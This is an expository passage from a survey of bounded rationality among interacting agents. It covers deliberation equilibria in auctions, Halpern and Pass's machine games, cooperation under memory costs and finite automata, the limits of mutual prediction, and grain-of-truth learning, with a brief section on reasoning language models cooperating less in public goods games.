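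| English | Open bids rise until one bidder is left | No | Yes |
| First-price | Sealed bids; the winner pays its own bid | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch | The price falls until someone accepts it | Yes | Yes |

In first-price and Dutch auctions, even perfectly rational bidders try to guess their rivals' valuations, because the ideal bid is just high enough to win. In a Vickrey auction where computing is free until a deadline, a bidder gains nothing by working out a rival's valuation, because it will bid its own valuation anyway and can't save unused computing time for anything else. If the bidder pays for each step of computing, it has a reason to investigate the rival's valuation, because learning that the rival will probably outbid it lets it stop paying to work out its own.

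The result for English auctions is more surprising, since the rising bids give a bidder information without any computation. But they show only that a rival is still interested, not how high it will bid, so a bidder may still use computation to find out the rival's limit before working on its own valuation. It does this only if it is uncertain what the rival's computation will yield. If the performance profile of the rival's algorithm already determines the answer, the bidder can consult the profile and learns nothing more by running the algorithm.

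### How common is strategic deliberation?

Larson and Sandholm looked for this behaviour under more realistic conditions (*Experiments on deliberation equilibria in auctions*). They used delivery data from a dispatch centre with 15 trucks and 300 deliveries, and a standard set of factory-scheduling problems with 100 jobs each. They ran existing algorithms on 1,000 instances from each of several sets to obtain performance profiles. They then used game-theory software to find all the equilibria when two companies with these profiles compete for a contract in a reverse Vickrey auction, where the lowest bid wins.

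When each company paid as much to work on its rival's problem as on its own, no equilibrium involved strategic deliberation. The formula from the newcomer's auction suggests this is because, at equal costs, working on the rival's problem can never save more than it costs.

In one scheduling case, a company worked on its rival's problem first once that was slightly cheaper than working on its own. Each step on its own problem cost 100. If a step on the rival's problem cost 97 or more, the company ignored that problem, but below 97 the only equilibrium had the company start with it. A threshold this high is plausible if the rival is nearly always unbeatable. In one of the sample scheduling profiles, the algorithm reaches the best grade of schedule in a single step 96 percent of the time, which would put the threshold at about 96.

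In the delivery problem, Larson and Sandholm tested much larger differences in price. Strategic deliberation was common when a rival's problem was very cheap to work on, but mostly in equilibria where the companies randomized. The same auctions usually had other equilibria in which one company computed only its own valuation and the other did nothing. The experiments show when strategic deliberation can be rational, but not how often it occurs. The results were also calculated for ideal bidders rather than observed in real ones. The software could handle only two steps of computation and a few grades of solution, which shows how far a company would be from finding its own deliberation equilibrium during an auction.

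### How much welfare is lost?

Larson and Sandholm, in *Miscomputing Ratio*, measure the damage when bidders choose their own computations selfishly:

miscomputing ratio = total welfare if a controller chooses everyone's computations ÷ total welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium

Bidders choose their own bids in both cases, so the ratio measures only the effect of the computing. A ratio of 1 means selfish computing does no harm.

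Suppose two bidders can compute their valuations of a contract for free until a deadline, and the contract is worth 100 to A and 99 to B. If both compute, A wins and pays 99, so the bidders' total gain is 1. A controller would forbid B to compute, so that A could win for nothing and gain 100. The ratio of the gain with the controller to the gain without it is therefore 100, and it grows without limit as the two valuations get closer. But the 99 that A pays is a transfer to the auctioneer, not a waste of resources. If welfare includes the auctioneer's revenue, the total is 100 either way and the ratio is 1.

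A small fee for computing can bring the bidders' own ratio back to 1. Suppose each must pay 0.50 to compute, and both know the results in advance. B stays out because it would lose both the auction and the fee, and A wins the auction at a price of zero. Larson and Sandholm overlook that the fee must be smaller than the gap between the valuations. With a fee of 2, there is a second equilibrium in which B computes and A stays out, since A would gain only 1 by outbidding B.

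These results concern selfish computing in general. They assume that every algorithm's output is predictable, so no bidder has a reason to work on a rival's problem. Strategic deliberation doesn't necessarily reduce welfare. When the newcomer examines its rival's valuation, the winner stays the same, and the newcomer's average spending on computation is 3, compared with 4 if it works only on its own valuation. Spending would fall to 2 if the established company's valuation were public, so the newcomer wastes an average of 1 on working out a valuation its rival already knows.

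### Can better rules remove the problem?

An auctioneer could try to design rules that make strategic deliberation pointless. Larson and Sandholm, in *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, prove that no auction can meet all of these conditions in every case:

- The bidders' actions affect the outcome.
- The auctioneer leaves the valuing to the bidders, who report only the valuations they have reached, complete or partial.
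- In equilibrium, no bidder has a reason to compute a rival's valuation.
- In equilibrium, no bidder has a reason to act in a way that would convince the others that its true valuation is impossible.

The theorem applies when each bidder's valuation depends only on its own circumstances, and its utility is that valuation minus its payment and computing costs. The bidders know one another's performance profiles and costs but can't see one another computing. The proof also relies on the technical assumption that a bidder who reports having done no computation on its own problem pays nothing.

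The delivery contract shows why the last two conditions conflict. If the rules reveal nothing about the established company's valuation before the newcomer has to decide what to compute, the newcomer will spend computing resources to find it out. If the auction instead has an early stage in which the established company signals whether its valuation is 60 or 10, and the newcomer believes the signal, it no longer needs to compute that valuation.

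But now the established company has a reason to lie. Suppose its valuation is 10. If it signals this honestly, the newcomer computes its own valuation, and half the time finds that it is 30 and wins. The other half, the established company wins, pays 5 and gains 5, so honesty gains it 2.5 on average. If it signals 60 instead, the newcomer gives up, and the established company gets the contract for nothing and gains 10.

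The theorem no longer applies if the auctioneer gives up one of its conditions. An auction that awards the contract at random meets all the others, but it is useless for finding the company that values the contract most. The bidders could also give the auctioneer their algorithms and data and let it do all the computing, which Larson and Sandholm consider unrealistic. They see more promise in an auctioneer who knows something about the bidders' computing costs and performance profiles and uses that knowledge to guide which bidders compute and when. Bidders with low computing costs could instead compute for everyone, if they have an incentive to share the results honestly.

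The proof shows that no auction can meet all the conditions in every case by giving one kind of case where they conflict, in which a rival's problem takes less computing to solve than the bidder's own. It leaves open whether some auction could meet them all when the bidders' problems take similar amounts of computing. The experiments suggest this may be possible.

### Do language models cooperate less when they reason?

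Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared such models with ordinary ones in six games of cooperation and punishment. In the public goods game, each player could keep 100 points or put them into a pool, which was doubled and divided equally among the group. OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only 20 percent. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step also made it contribute less.

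*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found a similar pattern in a repeated public goods game where players could pay to reward or punish one another. Reasoning models such as the o1 series had trouble cooperating, while some ordinary models kept cooperation high. GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, so these results may not hold for current models.

In such results, as in the guessing game, more thinking goes with lower payoffs, but the cause is different. In a public goods game with four players, a player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50, so keeping the points is always 50 better for that player. If the other three contribute, a player who works this out and keeps its points gets 250 instead of 200, and the others get less. If all four reason the same way, each gets 100 instead of 200, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the guessing game, agent 1's computation hurts agent 1 itself, because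 agent 2 knows about it and reacts. In a single round of the public goods game, the players choose at the same time, so nobody can react.

The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 also mixes the effect of reasoning with that of training, since the models differ in both. The prompting experiment is better evidence that reasoning itself matters, because it uses the same model throughout. But it shows only that reasoning changes how a model chooses, not that a model is worse off when others know it reasons. To test that, researchers would have to keep a model's reasoning the same and vary only whether its partners know about it.

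## What is the best program when the other agents are programs too?

A single limited agent acts well by running the bounded-optimal program, the best one its machine can run. When the other agents are programs too, a program's results depend on which programs it interacts with, and the designers of those programs must also choose which program to run.

### From a maximum to an equilibrium

In the matching game, both agents get 2 if they choose A, 1 if they choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. "Always A" and "always B" are each the best program against a copy of themselves, so neither is best against every program. A designer can still choose between them by giving a probability to each program its agent might meet and treating those programs as part of the environment. "Always A" is then better if the chance of meeting another "always A" is above one third. This works only if the probabilities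 don't depend on the designer's own choice, but they will if the other designer is trying to solve the same problem.

The maximum then gives way to a pair of programs, l₁ and l₂, that meet two conditions:

- V₁(l₁, l₂) ≥ V₁(l, l₂) for every program l that agent 1's machine can run
- V₂(l₁, l₂) ≥ V₂(l₁, l) for every program l that agent 2's machine can run

If each agent's program is a best response to the others' programs, the programs form a Nash equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian described a theorem of this kind, about limited players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, as essentially a result about bounded optimality. But equilibrium is a less definite standard than a maximum, because the matching game has more than one equilibrium and some games between limited agents have none.

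### Machine games

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) presents a general theory of such choices. In a machine game, each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, which takes the player's private information as input and outputs an action. Each run also has a complexity, a number that can represent running time, memory, program length, or the difficulty of replacing the player's existing program. A player's utility depends on everyone's information, actions and complexities, so a player may care about finishing before a rival as well as about its own complexity. The deliberation equilibrium in auctions is a closely related idea. Players in a machine game choose their machines without seeing one another's code.

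Halpern and Pass begin with a game for one player, who receives a random odd number and may say whether it is prime. A right answer earns 2 dollars, a wrong one loses 1,000, and declining to answer earns 1. Standard game theory ignores the effort of computation, so it recommends working out the answer however long the number is. If computation reduces the player's payoff, the player should test short numbers and decline long ones. Always guessing "composite" for long numbers would be worse than declining, because about 3 percent of odd numbers with 100 binary digits are prime, and at that length the player would lose about 27 dollars on average.

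If the player declines and the number is prime, a program that just prints "prime" would have been as fast and earned a dollar more. Some such program exists for every number, but declining is still the best policy because the player can't tell which program to use without doing the computation. So in a machine game, a strategy that is best on average need not be best for each piece of private information the player might receive, although it would be in ordinary game theory.

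The revelation principle, another standard result, can fail when payoffs depend on how much the players communicate. According to this principle, whatever players can achieve in equilibrium with a mediator's help, they can also achieve by truthfully telling some mediator everything they know and following its advice. In a game from Halpern and Pass, with figures invented here, two players each hold a 1,000-digit binary number. The numbers are either identical or agree in at most 9 places. The players win if they correctly state which, provided that neither has sent more than 10 digits. They can do this by each sending their first 10 digits to a mediator, who compares them, since different numbers cannot agree in all 10 places. Sending the whole number would break the limit, so full disclosure is never an equilibrium, whatever the mediator does with the information.

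### A game with no equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. In the only equilibrium of the ordinary game, both players choose at random, with a probability of one third for each option. Halpern and Pass give a program that always makes the same choice a complexity of 1 and a program that randomizes a complexity of 2, and they subtract complexity from each player's winnings. No equilibrium is left:

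1. Suppose player 1 randomizes. Against any given program, the best single choice wins at least as much on average as any random mixture, and it costs 1 less. Player 1 would therefore switch to that choice.
2. The same is true of player 2, so in equilibrium both players would have to make fixed choices.
3. When both choices are fixed, at least one player isn't winning and could win by changing its choice.

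The argument works for any extra penalty on randomizing, however small. The equilibrium can also disappear without such a penalty. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation carry no penalty and the only source of randomness is a fair coin. A program that tosses the coin at most T times makes each choice with a probability equal to a whole number divided by 2^T, which is never exactly one third.

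In this second version, the players can come extremely close to an equilibrium. A program can toss two coins and play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads. On two tails it tosses again, and if it is still tossing when the free time runs out, it plays rock. If both players use this program, neither can gain more than a minute amount by switching. Halpern and Pass note that every machine game has an approximate equilibrium of this kind, in which no player can gain more than some amount ε by switching, and they think it can guide play. Whether it can depends on how small ε is. When randomizing lowers a player's payoff by an extra 1, at least one player in every pair of programs can gain 1 or more by switching, which is as much as winning a round is worth.

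Perfect randomness matters less against a limited opponent. Professional tennis players switch the side they serve to more often than they would by chance, and a receiver could exploit the pattern. Suppose a receiver can predict at best 51 percent of serves correctly, and wins a point for each correct prediction and loses one for each wrong one. Over 100 serves the receiver gains an average of 2 points, so predicting isn't worthwhile if the lost concentration takes away more than that. Halpern and Pass show that such a game can have an equilibrium in which the server uses imperfect randomness that takes little computation and the receiver doesn't look for the pattern.

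### When do limited agents have an equilibrium?

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if players can randomize among a finite set of deterministic programs and the act of randomizing doesn't itself reduce their payoffs. The proof also requires that private information be finite and payoffs computable. Choosing a program is then like choosing a move in an ordinary finite game, and John Nash proved that every such game has an equilibrium when players may randomize. The harder part of the proof is to show that a program can produce the required probabilities, which may be irrational numbers. Halpern and Pass defend their assumption about randomizing with an idea from Robert Aumann. On this view, each player runs a fixed program, and the probabilities describe the other players' beliefs about which one it is.

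If the set of programs is infinite, an equilibrium may not exist. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (2015) shows this for players who can use any program that runs in polynomial time. A player can always switch to a program that runs longer but still in polynomial time, so even a best response may not exist, and the result may be a "computational arms race". The paper suggests that capping the number of internal states could restore equilibrium.

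Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, restrict agents' behaviour instead of reducing their utility for the computation they use. An agent might have a broken motor, or too little memory to distinguish two situations. Bowling and Veloso represent each limitation by the set of strategies the agent can still follow, and ask when an equilibrium exists within those sets.

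A game with a single decision has an equilibrium if each agent's set of available strategies is convex, which means that an agent able to follow two strategies can also follow any blend of them. Agents that cannot randomize don't meet this condition, and they have no equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, learns only fixed choices, so two Q-learners can never both settle on best responses in that game.

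Convexity does not guarantee a stable pair of strategies when a game moves through several states. In Bowling and Veloso's counterexample, one agent chooses left or right, which usually takes both agents to the state on that side, where they play another round. Each agent has to use the same probabilities in every state, as if it couldn't tell the states apart. If the opponent plays its two options with equal probability, the agent that chooses the side does best by always going left or always going right. Mixing left and right is worse, because the agent will sometimes arrive on the left and then choose right. But the opponent can exploit an agent that never varies, so no pair of strategies is stable.

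Bowling and Veloso prove that an equilibrium does exist in several kinds of multi-state game:

- Each agent can adjust its behaviour in every state independently of the others, and values later rewards less than earlier ones.
- The agents' actions don't affect which state comes next. An example is a set of instruments on a space probe that follows a fixed course.
- Only one agent's actions affect the next state, and that agent can adjust its behaviour in every state independently.
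- All the agents receive the same payoffs.

The first three conditions also require convex sets, and the third assumes discounting. The last condition covers cooperating teams such as the planning rovers. The best joint policy their members can carry out is always an equilibrium, because any change that helped one member would help them all.

Bowling and Veloso also tested a learning program in rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself that had to play paper exactly half the time. The two settled into the equilibrium of the restricted game, in which the restricted player uses rock a third of the time and scissors a sixth. The unrestricted player won an average payoff of 1/6 per round without being told about its opponent's restriction. A restriction can never help the restricted agent in a zero-sum game, but it can in games where the agents' interests partly coincide.

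### Cooperation when counting has a cost

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Suppose two agents play exactly N rounds and both know N. Neither can be punished after the last round, so both defect in it. Defecting in the second-last round is then safe too, and so on back to the first. For unbounded players, constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome. People in experiments often cooperate for much of the game and earn more as a result.

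Halpern and Pass explain this by lowering a program's payoff when it uses memory. The tit-for-tat program cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It needs no memory in their model, because each program receives that move as an input. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 5 instead of 3 in that round. But a program must track the round number to do this, which takes memory.

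Let α be the penalty for using memory and δ the discount factor, so that a payoff in round m is multiplied by δ^m. Counting the rounds isn't worthwhile if α ≥ 2δ^N. The table shows the calculation for δ = 0.9 and α = 0.05.

| Rounds | Discounted value of the last-round gain | Is it worth paying 0.05 to count? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.697 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.243 | Yes |
| 35 | 0.0501 | Yes, barely |
| 36 | 0.0451 | No |

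With 36 rounds or more, therefore, a program doesn't benefit from counting them. Halpern and Pass also have to show that a program without memory can't do better than tit for tat. Such a program can't time its defection for the last round. If it defects earlier, it gains 2 but loses at least 6 in the next round, when tit for tat retaliates. It might instead defect with a small probability in every round, so that its first defection could fall in the last one. This fails if δ is above 0.5 and the game has more than two rounds, because the first defection is at least as likely to come before the last round as in it. Both conditions hold here, so a pair of tit-for-tat programs is an equilibrium and cooperates throughout.

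The result depends on discounting as well as on the charge. Without discounting, the last-round gain would be 2 however long the game was, and a charge of 0.05 would not outweigh it. Halpern and Pass need no discounting only if the charge for memory grows without limit as the game gets longer. Tit for tat is also not the only equilibrium. "Always defect" is another, because it needs no memory either and is the best reply to itself.

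If using memory lowers only one player's payoff, there is an equilibrium in which that player uses tit for tat and the other cooperates until the last round, then defects. The tit-for-tat player scores 8 less in that round than it would if both cooperated, but in a long game it still does far better than either player would if neither were penalized for using memory.

### Capping memory instead of charging for it

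An older line of work limits memory by representing each player's program as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton chooses each move based on its current state, then changes state based on the opponent's move. *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) showed that players limited in this way can cooperate in equilibrium, even though they maximize their own payoffs and know everything about the game.

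Neyman later restated the theorem precisely in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. For any whole number k, if the game is long enough and the cap on each automaton lies between the k-th root and the k-th power of the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium whose average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. With k = 10, each player in the example above would average at least 2.9 a round.

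An automaton cannot count to the end if its cap on states is smaller than the number of rounds, but the theorem also allows caps far larger than that. In the equilibria for these larger caps, as Halpern and Pass describe them, the players begin with random moves that each has to remember, which leaves too few states for counting the rounds.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994) allowed even larger caps. According to Neyman, they showed that cooperation is possible if the smaller of the two caps grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. A cap that grows exponentially at a high enough rate has no effect, because the automaton can then carry out any strategy. In a ten-round game, for example, the opponent's earlier moves can form 1,023 different histories, counting the empty one before the first round. An automaton with 1,023 states has one for each history, so its player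 goes back to defecting in every round.

These theorems show that cooperation is possible but don't guarantee it. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends them to two-player games in general and shows that long games have equilibria close to every average payoff that gives both players at least what they can guarantee themselves. These include averages barely better than constant defection.

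Halpern and Pass doubt that equilibria with such large automata can explain why people cooperate. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that a pattern meant to exhaust a machine's memory would collapse if noise changed any move. Tit for tat is far simpler, but noise harms it too. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat programs take turns defecting, and their average payoff falls from 3 to 0.

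### When a charge for memory undermines cooperation

If the prisoner's dilemma repeats forever, players without limits can easily sustain cooperation, because they can always punish a defector in a later round. In this setting, a penalty for memory makes cooperation harder. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) studies automata whose owners care about their average payoff minus a per-round penalty for each state.

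"Grim trigger" is a program that cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects forever. It needs one state for cooperating and one for punishing. When two such programs play each other, neither uses its punishing state, so either player could raise its payoff by deleting that state. But its program would then always cooperate, so the opponent would gain by defecting. Two tit-for-tat automata have the same problem.

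Cooperation can survive if the players have to use their punishing states at the start. In Muhammad and Joseph's solution, each program opens with a "password" of N rounds of defection and then cooperates, returning to the start if its opponent deviates. With a password of one round and a charge of c per state, each player gets 3 − 2c a round in the long run. A player who switched to "always defect" would receive −3 and 5 alternately, an average of 1, and pay for only one state. Switching therefore doesn't help as long as c is at most 2. For the payoffs used here, the general condition is:

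c ≤ (6N − 2) / (N(N + 1))

This allows a charge of up to 2 with a one-round password, 1.67 with two rounds and 1.33 with three, so the shortest password is the most robust. Muhammad and Joseph prove that no other automata can sustain mutual cooperation at a higher charge.

However, the password works only if players choose their programs once. After the first round, each could save c by switching to a one-state cooperator, and then cooperation breaks down as before. If players may replace their programs during the game, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium at any positive charge. The economist Ariel Rubinstein had found the same in 1986 for players who compare memory only to break ties between equally profitable programs. Taking turns exploiting each other remains an equilibrium up to a charge of 1, because it keeps both states of each program in use. It earns each player an average of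 0 before the charge.

Even this conclusion depends on whether players can randomize and how memory is defined. Hernández and Solan (2014) prove in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* that if players can randomize over their automata and memory is costly, equilibria can again produce every feasible average payoff that gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself. Tit for tat has no memory cost in Halpern and Pass's model but needs two states in Muhammad and Joseph's, where the opponent's last move can affect a program only by changing its state.

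### Who finds the equilibrium?

Finding an equilibrium can be too hard for a limited agent. In 2006 Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Chen and Deng extended this to games with only two players. Every problem in the class PPAD has a solution, but no known method solves the hardest ones quickly in every case. Standard methods do solve two-player zero-sum games in polynomial time. But these results measure difficulty relative to the size of the payoff table, which is enormous when the choices are programs or strategies for a long game. Neyman remarks that in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, just writing down the number of strategies would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

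In machine games, Halpern and Pass assume that the players already know the complexity of running every machine, and they don't count the computation needed to find the best one. They consider this reasonable for players with enough experience of the game. They can also represent a player who is unsure how long a program will take by making complexity depend on an unknown fact about the world. But the player then needs probabilities for that fact, and calculating them also takes computation.

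Halpern and Pass concede the point and suggest a remedy, which they had not yet worked out. A player would start with a few programs that it understands, including one for "thinking", which might produce more programs or better estimates of the existing ones. At any moment the player could choose a best response among the programs it knows.

The designer of a single agent also has to find the bounded-optimal program, but that program's value doesn't depend on what other designers choose. With several designers, each has to find an equilibrium and expect the others to have settled on the same one. In the 36-round game, a designer who chooses tit for tat because it is an equilibrium loses 8 in the first round if the other designer has chosen "always defect" for the same reason.

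### Can a suitable cost explain anything?

Halpern and Pass raise another objection to their own theory. If every alternative is penalised heavily enough, any strategies that programs can carry out, however foolish, become the best choice for each player whatever the others do. Because the theory can justify any behaviour in this way, it doesn't seem to explain why players behave as they do.

Halpern and Pass reply that switching costs are real: people do stay with strategies they know are second-best because changing is too much trouble. They add that the predictions come from particular assumptions about costs, such as a charge for memory or randomness, rather than from the framework. Researchers can test those assumptions. Halpern and Pass propose an experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players can see how many rounds remain on a counter, like the lap counters used in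 competitive swimming. If the counter changes how people play, remembering the round number was probably a burden.

The proposed test answers the objection for one assumption, because it gives evidence for that assumption that is independent of the cooperation it is supposed to explain. Designers of artificial agents are in a better position because they can measure running time and memory. But they still have to decide how much to penalize their use, and the contrasting results on tit for tat show how much can depend on that decision.

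### Judging agents by their regret

*Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) instead sets a standard that doesn't mention programs or the resources they use. It uses two conditions for socially intelligent agents, consistency and compatibility. It measures consistency by regret, which is how much worse an agent does than some alternative would have done against the moves its partner actually made.

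The alternative is the best single action in hindsight under the stricter of their two definitions. Under the weaker one, it is "fictitious play", a method that always chooses the best response to how often the partner has taken each action so far. The weaker definition therefore allows an agent to do badly against a partner whose changes of behaviour would also cause fictitious play to do badly. Loftin and colleagues think this definition is closer to what people and other real agents can achieve.

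Agents can meet both conditions, compatibility and consistency, as the following construction proves. The agent starts with a convention, an equilibrium of the single-round game that no other equilibrium beats for both players. It follows the convention while its regret stays below a threshold. If its regret reaches the threshold, the agent switches permanently to a learning method that keeps further regret low. When two agents with the same convention play each other, they will probably never switch, so they are compatible. Against any other partner, the learning method keeps the agent consistent.

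The guarantee is useful only in long interactions. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent must succeed with 95 percent probability, the formula that Loftin and colleagues derive allows, under the weaker definition, an average shortfall of about 0.06 per round over 10,000 rounds, but 0.6 over 100 rounds. The agent can also be slow to adapt. In the matching game, with payoffs halved to fit the scale, an agent whose convention is A would keep choosing A for nearly 1,200 of the 10,000 rounds against a partner who always chose B.

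This standard requires less of an agent than an equilibrium among programs does. The agent needs to know the payoffs and observe its partner's moves, but it doesn't need to know its partner's program or how much computation that program takes to run. Someone still has to find the convention, and that is at least as hard as finding any equilibrium. Two agents with different conventions may also fail to cooperate even though both meet the standard, just as an outsider may fail to cooperate with a population whose handshake it doesn't know.

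The two approaches also give different results for the prisoner's dilemma. A pair of tit-for-tat programs is an equilibrium of the 36-round machine game, but both programs fail the consistency test, as permanent cooperators do, because the regret calculation doesn't count the retaliation that defecting would provoke. A machine game includes that retaliation only by assuming that each player knows how the other's program would respond.

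## Can bounded agents predict one another?

A real agent has to find out how another agent will respond, either by reasoning about it or by watching it. Unlike the weather, which doesn't depend on the forecast, the other agent may be making its own predictions and may act differently because of what it expects the first agent to do.

Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, illustrated the problem in 1928 with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Moriarty. Holmes can take the train to Dover or get off at a station on the way. If Moriarty expects him to go to Dover, Holmes should get off early. If Moriarty expects him to get off early, Holmes should stay on, and so on without end.

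### Two programs that each predict the other

Matching pennies has the same structure. Two agents each choose heads or tails. Agent 1 wins a dollar from agent 2 if the choices match, and loses a dollar to agent 2 if they differ.

Suppose each agent is a program with access to the other's code. Program 1 could run program 2, see what it plays and copy it. This works if program 2 always plays heads. But if program 2 uses the same method, program 1 runs program 2, which runs program 1, and so on, and neither ever makes a move, however fast their machines are.

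No cleverer method can work for both programs either. Suppose both always finish and predict correctly. Program 1 plays the move it predicts for program 2, so their moves must match, but program 2 plays the opposite of the move it predicts for program 1, so their moves must differ. This is a contradiction, so at least one program must predict wrongly or fail to finish.

Alan Turing used this kind of reasoning, called a diagonal argument, to prove that no program can always tell whether another program will halt. Binmore brought it into game theory in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) and its 1988 sequel. He treated rational players as computing machines and concluded that perfect rationality is unattainable. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996), Nachbar restated the argument in terms of decision procedures, which take a description of the opponent's procedure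 and return a move. In matching pennies, no procedure gives the best reply to every possible opponent.

The difficulty remains when an agent forecasts probabilities instead of moves. For any rule that uses past moves to estimate the probability that the opponent will play heads next, a contrarian opponent can run the same rule, play heads when the estimate is one half or less, and play tails otherwise. Nachbar points out that the forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round. The contrarian needs only slightly more computation than the rule it defeats. An agent may therefore be able to predict much weaker opponents, but it can't count on predicting its equals.

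If two agents both choose their moves by tossing fair coins, each can correctly predict the other's probabilities but not its next move. Neither can gain by changing its strategy. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, but the agents still need some way to reach it.

### A grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, studies whether agents can learn to predict one another. The agents play the same game forever and see each other's moves. Each agent starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies its opponent might be using. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs.

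Kalai and Lehrer proved that these agents learn to predict each other if each prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy. Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The agents don't have to know each other's payoffs or assume that the opponent is rational.

The grain can be tiny because evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose agent 1 gives a probability of 0.001 to "always heads" and 0.999 to a fair coin. Each head doubles the odds in favour of "always heads", so the probability of "always heads" rises to 51 percent after ten heads in a row and 99.9 percent after twenty.

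But an opponent that is also learning follows a more complicated strategy than "always heads". Its strategy is a complete plan for responding to whatever agent 1 does, and that plan is a best response to its own beliefs about agent 1. So the agents need a set of possible strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategy in the set the other agent is using.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One strategy never defects first. Whatever probabilities an agent gives to these strategies, its best response is to cooperate until it thinks the opponent is likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. This best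 response is also in the set, so the agents end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

If tit for tat is added to the set of strategies, an agent's best response can fall outside the set. A patient agent that has defected may now want to try cooperating again, in case its opponent is playing tit for tat and will forgive it. But no strategy in the enlarged set defects unprovoked and then returns to cooperation.

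### Why optimizing makes agents harder to predict

Nachbar shows the same problem in matching pennies. Suppose each agent thinks the other is either tossing a fair coin, always playing heads or always playing tails, and gives each possibility some weight. Either agent could learn to predict any of these three strategies. But none of the three is a best response, because an agent following any of them ignores what it learns. An optimal plan for each agent is to guess in the first round and then repeat one move, which for agent 1 is whatever agent 2 played first and for agent 2 is the opposite of what agent 1 played first.

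If both start with heads, agent 1 keeps playing heads while agent 2 switches to tails for good, so agent 1 loses every round from the second on. It never changes its play, because it has seen agent 2 play both heads and tails, which rules out every hypothesis it considers except a fair coin. Agent 1 attributes even a thousand tails in a row to chance, and no other move would do better against a fair coin.

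A larger set of strategies doesn't solve the problem. Nachbar considers sets that treat both players and all moves alike, include trivial variants of each strategy (such as swapping heads and tails), and include at least one deterministic strategy. Suppose *s* is a deterministic strategy in agent 1's set. Agent 2's set then includes the variant that beats *s* in every round. If agent 1 could learn to predict that variant, it would do better to abandon *s*, so *s* can't be a best response for an agent able to predict every strategy in agent 2's set. Randomizing doesn't help, because a randomized strategy is optimal only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are optimal too.

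Suppose each agent can learn to predict every program of up to 1,000 lines. Exploiting those predictions takes a program of more than 1,000 lines, which the other agent may be unable to predict. Raising the limit to 2,000 lines doesn't solve the problem, because exploiting the predictions then takes a program of more than 2,000 lines.

Nachbar's theorem holds in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors however patient the players are, and in many other games if the players are impatient. It shows that open-minded beliefs don't guarantee successful learning, but it doesn't show that learning usually fails. Agents can learn if their beliefs favour the right strategies from the start, though that assumes part of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain.

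Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a stronger conclusion for players who don't know each other's exact payoffs. In their example, the players of matching pennies compete for prizes such as ice cream and milkshakes, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round:

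1. If a player is certain to choose one side, a good predictor will expect this and exploit it. Both players therefore can't predict well unless they randomize.
2. A perfectly rational player randomizes only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it.
3. Whether they are depends on the player's forecast, which it bases on a finite record of past moves. Only a finite number of forecasts are possible at any point.
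4. If tastes can vary continuously, the probability that any of these forecasts makes the two options exactly equal is zero.

A small change to the payoffs shows how demanding the second step is. If agent 1 gets an extra 0.1 for matching on heads, it is indifferent between heads and tails only when it expects the other agent to play heads with probability 2/4.1, or about 0.4878. If it forecasts 0.488 instead, its expected payoff is 0.0008 higher from heads than from tails, and a perfect maximizer must play heads for certain.

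Foster and Young extend the result to patient players and to every method of learning from observed moves. Their version covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the available moves, with small random amounts added to the payoffs once, before play begins. With probability 1, at least one player's forecasting errors never fade, and play doesn't settle near an equilibrium.

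The result depends on agents maximizing perfectly. An agent that would toss a coin when its options differ by 0.0008 falls outside the theorem, so slightly imperfect agents may be able to predict each other where perfect ones can't. An observer who looks only at averages may also miss the failure. In matching pennies, two players using fictitious play each choose heads about half the time in the long run, although neither is randomizing.

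### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Leike and colleagues use an imaginary device called a reflective oracle to construct a large set of strategies that contains its own best responses. The oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" Programs may consult the oracle as they run, so it also answers questions about programs whose output depends on its answers. It must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability equals *p*, it may answer at random.

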